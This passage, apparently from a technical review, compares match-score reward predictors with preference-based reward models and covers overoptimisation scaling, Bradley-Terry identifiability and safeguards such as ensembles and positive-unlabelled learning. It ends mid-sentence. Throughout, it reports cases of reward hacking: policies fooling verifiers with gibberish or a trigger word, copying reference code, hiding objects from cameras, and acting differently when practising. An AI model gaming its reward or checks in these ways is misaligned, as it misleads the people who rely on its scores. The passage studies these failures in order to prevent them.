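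Training the first agent for longer did not always make relearning worse. In a smaller grid with a reward in one corner, new agents did about as well whether the first agent had trained for a long or a short time, even though the learned reward eventually drifted further from the true one. The researchers suggest that in such a simple task the first agent either finds the best policy or fails completely, leaving little room for a gradual decline. They also caution that the tasks were small, with simple rewards, and that failures in more complex tasks may have other causes.

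The results suggest that match data can be too advanced as well as too elementary. A predictor fitted to an expert's matches may give a beginner a poor training signal.

### The overoptimisation curve

*Overoptimisation* means training on a proxy reward past the point where the true reward stops rising and begins to fall. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of it in language models. Measuring the true reward would have required many human judgements, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its output the "gold" reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the comparisons to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies.

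They optimised by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy selects one. They measured how far each method had moved the policy from its starting point by the *KL divergence*, which is zero if two policies behave identically and grows as one of them favours answers that the other rarely gives. For best-of-n, it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold reward was close to

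$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constant α describes the initial benefit of optimising, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward rises by 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, returns to its starting level at *d* = 5 and then falls below it. The proxy reward keeps rising, so it doesn't show the decline. With reinforcement learning, the rise and the fall both required a larger change in the policy.

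Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still held with 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same ones didn't. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence worked like stopping early and didn't raise the peak.

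*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences. Overoptimisation therefore still occurs without a separate reward model, because the policy can fit a limited set of judgements too closely.

### What later studies changed

Khalaf and colleagues later proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases with best-of-n and some similar methods. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

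The outcome depends on which options the errors favour. Errors that leave the ranking intact do no harm, as with the changed video backgrounds. The proxy can also improve while the true reward stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which a prompt change raised a system's score for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting it to imitate the expected vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects did not improve.

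Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the greatest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. More optimisation therefore helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*, after which the data are the limit. The returns on data are small. If the gain followed √log *M* exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

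Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, choosing among up to 8,192 answers per question. For their smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward and log *M* explained 99.0%, so the two are hard to tell apart. Growth in proportion to √*M* or *M* fitted much worse, at 80.3% and 57.1%. These results are for comparisons, and the numbers may not apply to a predictor fitted to match scores, because a score may contain more information than a choice between two answers.

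New evidence also suggests that the most accurate proxy may not be the best training signal. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing the better of two stories, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on stories written by people. But in seven of eight comparisons, the models trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

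With one reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a writer trained with an untrained version of the same judge had reached 542. In another test, an earlier version of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. Reasoning and non-reasoning judges also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not have been the cause.

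Raychev and colleagues also found that larger writers could peak sooner. With a reasoning judge, a writer with 8 billion parameters peaked after about 130 training steps and one with 4 billion after about 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of training. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured how far a policy had moved, not how many steps it took. Larger judges generally produced better writers, even when the judge was larger than the writer. With an immediate judge, loosening the constraint that kept the writer close to its starting policy raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122.

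The gold judge in these experiments was a language model that answered immediately, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar judges. A different model preferred the stories by writers trained with immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories by a highly rated writer began with the same line. This suggests that a writer can exploit a gold judge's preferences too, so a rising gold rating doesn't prove that the stories are getting better.

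Researchers also differ on whether a trainer can know when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats reward functions as directions in space and assumes a known limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. From this it derives an exact condition for when a policy change could lower the true reward, so a cautious trainer could stop before making one. Maier and colleagues argue that the point where optimisation turns harmful cannot be located in advance. Both can be right, because trainers seldom know the limit on the proxy's error that the theorem requires. A trainer whose agent still plays matches can see a decline in the true score, but only after it has begun.

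### When the policy changes what the predictor sees

In the cases so far, the predictor receives accurate information and gives the wrong reward. An agent can also earn a false reward by changing the information the predictor receives. In the tomato-watering environment that Laidlaw and colleagues used, a robot earns true reward for keeping plants watered. If it stands in a certain sprinkler, all the plants appear to be watered. The designers wrote the proxy to count them as watered, as a system that relied on its camera would. The robot trained on the proxy earned 2.35 in true reward, less than half what the base policy earned.

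A learned predictor could make this mistake even if it learned a sensible rule. "Reward the robot when the plants look watered" works as long as the plants' appearance reliably shows whether they were watered. More data may not help. Suppose the same image appears 100 times in the training data, 95 times because the plants were watered and 5 times because the robot stood in the sprinkler. The best prediction for that image is 0.95. A robot that spends all its time in the sprinkler receives 0.95 per step, while its true reward is 0.

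In this example, the robot sees an image that was common in the data, so coverage looks good if we count images. The earlier guarantee requires the predictor's input to determine the true reward, and it fails here because two different situations produce the same input. A larger network given the same image would have the same problem. A soil moisture sensor could distinguish the two situations, unless the robot found a way to wet only the sensor.

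In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish exploiting an evaluator's blind spots from interfering with the tests, logs or cameras it relies on. A predictor that uses the score display, like the one Michaud and colleagues fitted to Seaquest, would be open to such interference if any action could change the display without scoring.

The change can also be gradual and unintended. Maier and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that alters its users' behaviour over time. A predictor fitted to the users' earlier behaviour would then score recommendations for people whose habits the system had changed.

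## Comparison with reward models trained on preferences

A preference-based reward model learns from judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Like a match-score predictor, it outputs a number that an agent maximises, so both can fail in similar ways. Much of the evidence on how agents exploit learned rewards, including McKinney and colleagues' relearning experiments and the overoptimisation curves, comes from these preference-based models. But a comparison contains different information from a score, and often different errors.

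| | Match-score predictor | Preference-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A number for a step or a whole match | A choice between two behaviours |
| Usual loss | Squared error, or cross-entropy for yes-or-no scores | Cross-entropy on the choice |
| What the labels determine | The reward itself, including its zero and scale | Differences in total reward between behaviours |
| Later check | The score of the next match | Usually more judgements of the same kind |

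### What a comparison can identify

Most preference-based reward models use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. McKinney and colleagues' program used the same formula to choose between recordings. Here the items are *segments*, or short stretches of behaviour. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the total predicted rewards of two segments, then

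$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)}}, \qquad S_i = \sum_t \hat R(s^i_t, a^i_t)$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and people's choices. If the predicted rewards total 2 for the first segment and 1 for the second, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first segment and 1.31 if they chose the second.

Only the difference between the totals affects the prediction. Adding a constant *c* to every reward raises the total of a *k*-step segment by *kc*, so for two segments of equal length

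$$(S_1 + kc) - (S_2 + kc) = S_1 - S_2$$

For example, rewards of 0, 0, 1 against 0, 0, 0 give the same predicted preference as 5, 5, 6 against 5, 5, 5. Training on scores with squared error separates the two cases, because predicting 5 for a step that scored 0 gives a squared error of 25. Doubling every prediction would also increase the error, so regression determines both the zero point and the scale of the rewards.

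*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited data from it could recover a reward that leads to the same best policies. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the best policies when all episodes last equally long, but it can change them when the agent can end an episode early. Suppose a task takes ten steps and earns 1 at the end, while quitting takes one step and earns nothing. If the learned rewards are all 0.2 too low, finishing earns −1 and quitting earns −0.2, so the agent quits. If they are all too high, the agent gains by stalling. Comparing segments of different lengths can determine the constant, because adding *c* to every reward changes the difference between the total rewards of segments with *k*₁ and *k*₂ steps by (*k*₁ − *k*₂)*c*.

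The scale of a reward model trained on preferences depends on people's mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better segment 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1 and 88% of the time when it is higher by 2, so the rate of inconsistent choices shows how large the difference is. A person who never made mistakes would choose the better segment every time, whether it was better by 0.1 or by 10. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy comparisons of this kind can reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. The result requires unlimited data and mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

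Without information about scale, an agent may misjudge risks. Suppose people always prefer outcome A to B and B to C. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit these choices, and so do rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0. An even chance of A or C is worth 1.5 under the first set and 0.75 under the second, so an agent maximizing expected reward would take that chance under the first set and choose B under the second. Scores for the three outcomes would determine which set is correct.

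Scores have less of an advantage over preferences when each match gives only one score. Skalse and colleagues prove that the exact returns of whole episodes determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at the start. Noisy comparisons of whole episodes leave the same ambiguity, except that the starting potential can be any constant. Neither kind of data therefore determines how to divide the reward among the steps, which is the problem Ren and colleagues address in their work on redistribution.

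Neither match scores nor preferences constrain the reward for a transition that cannot occur in matches. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, can transfer even less reliably. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability in matches. The action is equally attractive whether the reward of 1 is for reaching A or for reaching B, so the expert behaves the same way under both reward functions. But if the action always leads to A during practice, it earns 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. A predictor trained on match scores can learn which is correct, but only if it receives the next state. With only the state and action, it would learn 0.5, which is wrong during practice in either case.

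Comparisons also need to connect the situations that the agent will choose between. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that they reveal relative rewards only for items or features linked by similar comparisons. If people compare poems only with poems and summaries only with summaries, their choices don't show whether a good poem is better than a good summary, though a network may still generalise between the two groups. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that classical results about the Bradley-Terry model don't apply directly to a single network that scores every prompt and answer.

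### Learning from choices between clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the true reward. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. The person could also declare a tie or skip the pair. A network fitted to these choices supplied the agent's reward.

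The agent acted, people compared clips and the network trained on their answers at the same time, so the network kept receiving comparisons of the agent's recent behaviour. The agent's reward was the average of several predictors, and the system favoured pairs of clips on which those predictors disagreed when choosing what to show people. The researchers assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance that a person would prefer the clip with the higher reward therefore never exceeded 95%, however large the difference in reward. This reduced the effect of careless answers on the fit.

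The researchers blacked out the score display in all seven Atari games because the network could otherwise have read the reward from the screen, as Michaud and colleagues' Seaquest predictor later did. They also removed episode endings that depended on the agent's behaviour, such as a robot falling over, because an ending can reveal something about the task. This also made the unknown constant in the rewards matter less, since the agent had no early endings to seek or avoid.

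Christiano and colleagues also tested their method without human error by using *synthetic labels*, for which a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, agents with 700 synthetic labels nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward.

The Atari results were more mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, they eventually came close but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but never reached the same performance.

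Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward did better on the robot tasks because it was denser, giving positive rewards to behaviour that usually came before high rewards. In the conference version of the paper, they add that changes in the scale of the rewards or in a setting that encourages exploration might explain the difference instead. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

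Human labels clearly helped in Enduro, a racing game. An agent moving at random rarely overtakes another car, so both the true reward and the synthetic labels gave it little to learn from. Human labelers tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels outscored one trained on the true reward with nearly the same algorithm. It did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward with DQN, a different algorithm. Human labels also beat synthetic ones in Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In both cases, the human labels gave the agent information about how to succeed that was hard to learn from the true reward.

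These comparisons were possible because most of the tasks had a known reward. The researchers also taught behaviours for which they had no reward function, including backflips by a one-legged robot. The backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers had no score to report, so they provided a video as evidence of success.

### Comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues also tested score regression directly. The program supplied each clip's true total reward, and the network learned to predict it by minimising the squared error. The researchers intended to keep the rest of the method the same.

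On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, even though a clip's total reward contains more information than a choice between two clips. The researchers attribute this to large variations in the size of the rewards. With squared error, predicting 90 for a clip whose total is 100 gives a loss of 100, while predicting 0 for a clip whose total is 1 gives a loss of only 1. Training may therefore fit the large rewards and miss small differences that a poorly performing agent needs to learn from. Learning from comparisons only requires the network to predict a higher total for the better clip, and the loss becomes small once that total is clearly higher.

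In Atari, the researchers limited each reward to between −1 and 1, so the network in effect only had to predict whether it was positive, negative or zero. Neither kind of label was consistently better there, though results in individual games differed significantly. This suggests that the size of the rewards, rather than the use of scores, caused most of the trouble on the robot tasks. Rescaling match scores might avoid this problem, but limiting every reward to the same range would discard differences that matter in robotics. The experiment used 700 labels per robot task, so it doesn't show whether regression would catch up with more data.

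Clip length also mattered. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips would have required considerably more comparisons for the same results. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame. People needed some time to understand even a short clip, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which this didn't take up too much of the evaluation time.

### What happened without new labels

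In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the resulting agents did poorly. As an agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips did not cover, and the network had learned only part of the true reward. Maximising that part sometimes produced strange behaviour.

In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They kept the ball in play through extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. An untrained player misses often and rarely scores, so its clips probably taught the network much more about missing than about beating the opponent.

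New labels could close this gap, but they would not help in Rajendran and colleagues' wall practice, where the agent can't win a point however accurate the predictor is.

### Errors in human judgements

Human labels were usually somewhat less useful than synthetic ones. On the robot tasks, they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they were better. On most Atari games, they did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Each result with human labels comes from a single run. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from labelling mistakes, disagreements between people labelling the same run, or bursts of labelling that covered too narrow a range of behaviour. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips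 of the game are confusing.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) later added demonstrations by human players to the preference data. Its agents were trained without the games' own rewards. In seven of nine games they scored higher than agents trained to imitate the human players, and in two they reached superhuman scores. The learned rewards still led to some reward hacking.

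Random mistakes become less important as the number of labels grows. Consistent biases don't. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people who don't examine every pair closely and sometimes fall back on a default choice. Let *q* be the probability that a person chooses option *i* over option *j*. In the paper's model,

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta(v_i - v_j) + \eta$$

where *v* is an option's reward, β is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and η is the person's default leaning. Suppose people choose a longer answer over a shorter one 73% of the time, which makes the left side 1. With β = 1, the longer answer may be better by 1 and the leaning zero. The answers may also be equally good with a leaning of 1 towards length, or the longer answer may be worse by 1 with a leaning of 2. All three explanations predict exactly the same choices, so neither more choices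 of the same kind nor a larger network can decide between them.

Agents can exploit raters' biases. A survey by Wang and colleagues describes how language models trained on human preferences become wordy or agree too readily with the user. Reward models learn that raters tend to approve of an authoritative tone and neat formatting, which the language model can produce more easily than a better answer. A more accurate model of the raters would not remove this problem, because it would reproduce their biases more accurately.

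### Why some developers avoided learned rewards

Developers can sometimes avoid human judgements by training language models on problems with checkable answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, mainly distinguishes rewards computed by a fixed program from rewards estimated by a network. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on code, so these tasks need no reward predictor. The guide recommends making a task checkable whenever possible, but most requests for open-ended help are not checkable.

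The Chinese company DeepSeek followed this approach. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever possible, because they resist manipulation, and a learned reward model for the rest. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek used only rules, which checked the answer and its format. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition for secondary-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen language models exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the training process.

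DeepSeek used preferences to make a later model, R1, more helpful. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order to counter position bias. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with clear differences and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. Even so, it used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

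This is direct evidence that a preference reward can diverge from ability, but the preferences came from a language model, so human error can't be the immediate cause. The paper also reports no comparison of learned and rule-based rewards on the same reasoning tasks. Preference rewards may still have been useful in small amounts. R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 over the stage that included them, while its mathematics score hardly changed. However, DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs with a prompt in ArenaHard's format, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to that kind of judge.

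### Verifiers fitted to right and wrong answers

Rules for checking answers can be too strict and may reject "180 minutes" when the stored answer is "3 hours". A learned *verifier* is a network that decides whether an answer is correct. When trained on labels of right and wrong answers, it resembles a match-score predictor more closely than a preference model does, because each label is a checkable fact about a single attempt. Its task is often easier because it can compare the attempt with a known solution.

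Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested rules and learned verifiers on mathematical problems. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but on average the rules rejected 14% of correct answers. The rules missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solved problems whose answers were harder to match. The researchers therefore used a small language model to recheck every answer the rules rejected, and used the combined verdict as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter model.

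| Reward used in training | Best average score | Behaviour of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.0 | Not applicable |
| Rules only | 55.0 | Stayed close to the reference verdicts |
| Rules plus an ordinary language model | 57.3 | Stayed close to the reference verdicts |
| Rules plus a language model fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6 | Rose far above the reference verdicts |

The reference verdicts came from GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators. Fine-tuning had made the verifier more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 training steps, the model being trained began to earn high rewards for a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or for long gibberish, and its real accuracy then collapsed. The model exploited the verifier even though the verifier's labels were checked and concerned correctness rather than preference.

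How a verifier reaches its verdict also seems to matter. The fine-tuned verifier wrote out its reasoning first, and misleading text in an answer could influence that reasoning. xVerify-3B-Ia, another verifier, gave its verdict directly. Adversarial opening phrases fooled it 0.2% of the time, compared with 35% for the fine-tuned verifier. When Huang and colleagues trained with xVerify, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference verdicts. This supports using direct verdicts, but the verifiers also differed in size and training data. The ordinary language model in the table also failed many of the adversarial tests, but the model being trained did not exploit its weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was not capable enough to find them.

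### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of mistakes by rules, tests and learned verifiers. They found that the kind of error affected training more than the error rate. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a right one. If the errors are random, the average reward is ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a right one, and the difference is

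$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the training signal is weaker but still favours right answers. In a study by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model reached 72.0% accuracy even when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. The error rate that models can tolerate varies, though, and another model collapsed at 30%.

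Errors that depend on the answer can do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues, also in the review, made a verifier accept any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include it, and its accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the trick worked only half the time, the model didn't learn it. A wrongly accepted answer that is rare at first can become the model's usual answer, so the error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to the eventual damage. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) adds that the effect depends on how many questions share the same wrongly accepted answer. With the error rate held constant, this sharing can suppress or amplify reward hacking.

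Programs that check answers can also have exploitable errors. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics processors. Some models copied the reference code or called it, which passed the correctness check without solving the task. The developers switched to a more capable model and gave zero reward to answers that used certain ready-made functions. In *X-Coder* (2026), 60 of 700 attempts at programming problems contained a suspicious shortcut, usually memorised example answers. All but one of the 60 failed the hidden tests, so the shortcuts contributed almost nothing to the reported scores. A check that used only the published examples could have rewarded them.

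When a program can't judge an output, developers often ask a language model to grade it against a list of criteria, called a *rubric*. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a judge that agreed with a reference panel 76 to 82% of the time with one that agreed 92% of the time. The more accurate judge reduced exploitation, and its rewards tracked the panel's closely. But the panel still rejected 15 to 21% of the criteria that this judge newly credited on medical questions, and 19 to 28% on science questions. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code until the language-model judge wrongly approved them. An added style check stopped this exploit.

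### Shared problems and problems specific to preferences

Poor coverage of situations in the training data affects every learned reward, whatever its labels. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents failed even though a program had derived the labels from the true reward, so the cause was missing situations rather than rater error. Exploitation has also affected preference models, a verifier trained on checked answers, and even fixed programs. But a correct program applies the same rule to situations nobody foresaw, while a network has to extrapolate to them, so there is little reason to train a predictor when a program can score practice directly.

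Rater bias comes from the people or models that supply the labels, so match scores given by a person have it too. An owner who only glances at a cleaned floor introduces the same bias whether they give a score or a preference. Synthetic comparisons don't have this bias, and neither do scores in Pong and chess, where the rules define success.

Researchers who use preferences also tend to have no true score to check against. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that studies of reward hacking usually rely on indirect evidence, such as later evaluations, because the true reward for a single output is unavailable. When the reward model is trained on preferences, even a later evaluation may consist of more judgements with the same biases. An agent that learns between matches lacks the true score only during practice. If practice has damaged some behaviour, the next match can reveal the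 damage, provided that match requires the behaviour.

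## Tests and safeguards for predicted rewards

A trainer can regularly compare predicted rewards with true ones from real matches. But matches are scarce, and a match set aside for testing can't also be used to train the predictor. Other safeguards take computing time or limit useful improvement, and each misses some kind of error.

### Testing the predictor before practice

The trainer should hold out whole matches for testing, not randomly chosen moments. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a random split puts near copies of training examples into the test set, and a predictor can score well by memorising the training examples.

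When rewards are rare, a low average error is weak evidence that a predictor works. Counting missed rewards and false alarms separately is more useful, as is checking the largest overestimates, because training will steer the agent toward them. If none of 30 held-out matches contains a serious overestimate, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is still about one match in ten. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes about 300 matches without one.

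A trainer can test the predictor without extra matches by altering its inputs, as in the tests that exposed the wrong rule in Michaud and colleagues' gridworld. The prediction should stay the same when the trainer changes something irrelevant, such as the background, and change when the trainer removes something that matters, such as the goal. These tests only catch rules that somebody thinks to test, and neither they nor held-out matches show which situations the agent will reach once it starts training.

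### Refreshing the predictor with new scores

Refitting the predictor with scores from new matches keeps it up to date with the agent's behaviour. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe updating the evaluator alongside the policy to stop the policy from adapting to a fixed evaluator's blind spots.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how well this works for language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and supplied the "gold" reward. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of answers that the current policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers fitted a much smaller reward model to these comparisons and trained the policy on its output.

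Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds. In the first round, the gold reward became negative once the policy had moved far from its starting point. With refreshed reward models, it stayed positive at the same distance. Most versions gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample, although refitting then takes longer each time. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. A better reward model therefore may not rescue an agent that has already trained on a worse one, which is a reason to keep saved copies of the agent, although going back to one loses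 whatever the agent has learned since.

Updating the reward model more often isn't enough by itself. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates its reward model after every batch of 64 prompts and then immediately updates the policy. It reports that earlier methods of this kind eventually deteriorated sharply.

New match scores also can't correct the predictor's mistakes if the agent exploits them only in practice. Rajendran and colleagues' agents received a flag indicating whether they were practising, so they could behave differently in matches. A trainer could occasionally set the flag to "practice" during a match and score the practice policy directly, though the agent would probably get a poor result. This wouldn't correct predictions about events that never happen in a match, such as a ball bouncing off a practice wall.

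### Penalising disagreement

An ensemble of predictors can give a warning before any new score arrives. If its members agree on familiar situations and disagree on an unfamiliar one, the trainer can lower the reward there:

$$\hat R_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_i\, \hat R_i(s,a) - k \cdot \text{sd}_i\, \hat R_i(s,a)$$

Here sd is the standard deviation across the members, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five networks predict 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.31, so with *k* = 1 the agent receives 0.09. If all five had predicted 0.4, it would receive 0.4. Another option is to use the lowest prediction, which is 0.2 in the first case.

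Averaging five networks removed the worst failures in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, but later results vary. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. With 70 million parameters per model, averaging their rewards was not significantly better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, taking either the average or the minimum reward did much better, and by the fourth round both came close to a single model trained on all the data.

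*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) takes a related approach and weakens the policy's updates where the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward. Any such method has to estimate where that gap is large, and disagreement between networks is a poor guide when they have all learned the same wrong rule. If five predictors all reward the absence of a visible goal, they will all score deleting the goal highly, and the disagreement penalty will be close to zero. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which reward ensembles left some errors unresolved.

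An ensemble also multiplies the computing needed for each prediction. The penalty can discourage the agent from trying a good new strategy, since that strategy is unfamiliar too.

### Learning where the predictor is reliable

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, train a second network to judge whether a state is one where the predictor can be trusted. If this network's output *D*(*s*) is 0.5 or less, the agent receives no reward:

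$$\hat R_{\text{safe}}(s) = \begin{cases}\hat R(s) & \text{if } D(s) > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The scored states are examples of where the predictor is reliable, because the trainer can check its accuracy there. The trainer has no certain examples of where it is unreliable. The agent's experience contains some, but it also contains ordinary states much like the scored ones. If the trainer labelled all of that experience unreliable, the second network would learn to reject everything except the exact recordings in the scored data.

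Xu and Denil instead treat the agent's experience as an unlabelled mixture. This is *positive-unlabelled learning*, in which a classifier learns from examples of one class and a pool that contains both. It requires an estimate of *p*, the share of the pool that is reliable. Let ℓ be the classifier's average loss on a set of states if every state in the set had the given label. The total loss is then

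$$p\,\ell_{\text{scored}}(\text{reliable}) + \max\left(0,\ \ell_{\text{agent}}(\text{unreliable}) - p\,\ell_{\text{scored}}(\text{unreliable})\right)$$

The subtraction estimates the loss on the unreliable states without identifying them. Suppose that labelling everything unreliable gives an average loss of 0.6 on the agent's states and 0.9 on the scored ones. If half the agent's states are reliable, they should account for 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the 0.6, which leaves 0.15 for the unreliable half. A real loss can't be negative, so a negative estimate is a sign of overfitting, and the maximum keeps the network from profiting from it. (In practice, Xu and Denil allow a little slack below zero.)

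The tests used a simulated walker and a robot arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack two cubes. The predictors learned from camera images of 50 scored episodes, or 200 for stacking. Agents trained on an ordinary predictor learned to earn reward without doing the task. The walker held a walking pose without moving. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the banana but still earned a high reward because the gripper was out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, it hid all the objects from the camera. The second network learned to cancel the reward in these situations.

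With this safeguard, the lifting agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward, and the stacking agent also reached the best performance. A version that labelled all the agent's experience as unreliable started equally well on stacking but then got worse. Using the lowest prediction from an ensemble helped the walker at first, but it soon got worse because none of the predictors was reliable in the states it had reached.

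The safeguard also worked when the scored data and the training environment contained differently shaped background objects, which suggests it may work when practice environments look different from the match. But Xu and Denil kept *p* fixed, although it should rise as the agent improves. They found the best value for the lifting task, 0.5, by trial and error.

The method assumes that rewards are never negative. If a miss scores −1, replacing an unreliable prediction of −1 with 0 makes the unfamiliar state more attractive. The method also can't detect a false reward in a state that looks familiar. For example, if the scored data include watered plants, the prediction for the view from the sprinkler that makes every plant look watered will count as reliable.

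### Limiting how far the policy moves

A trainer can also keep the agent close to behaviour that the match data cover. Language-model developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the new policy π is more likely to choose an action than the starting policy π₀ was:

$$\hat R(s,a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

With β = 0.1, an action that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 of its reward.

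This penalty considers only the choice of action. In a long task, a small change in steering at each step can take a car somewhere entirely new. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Their method maximises

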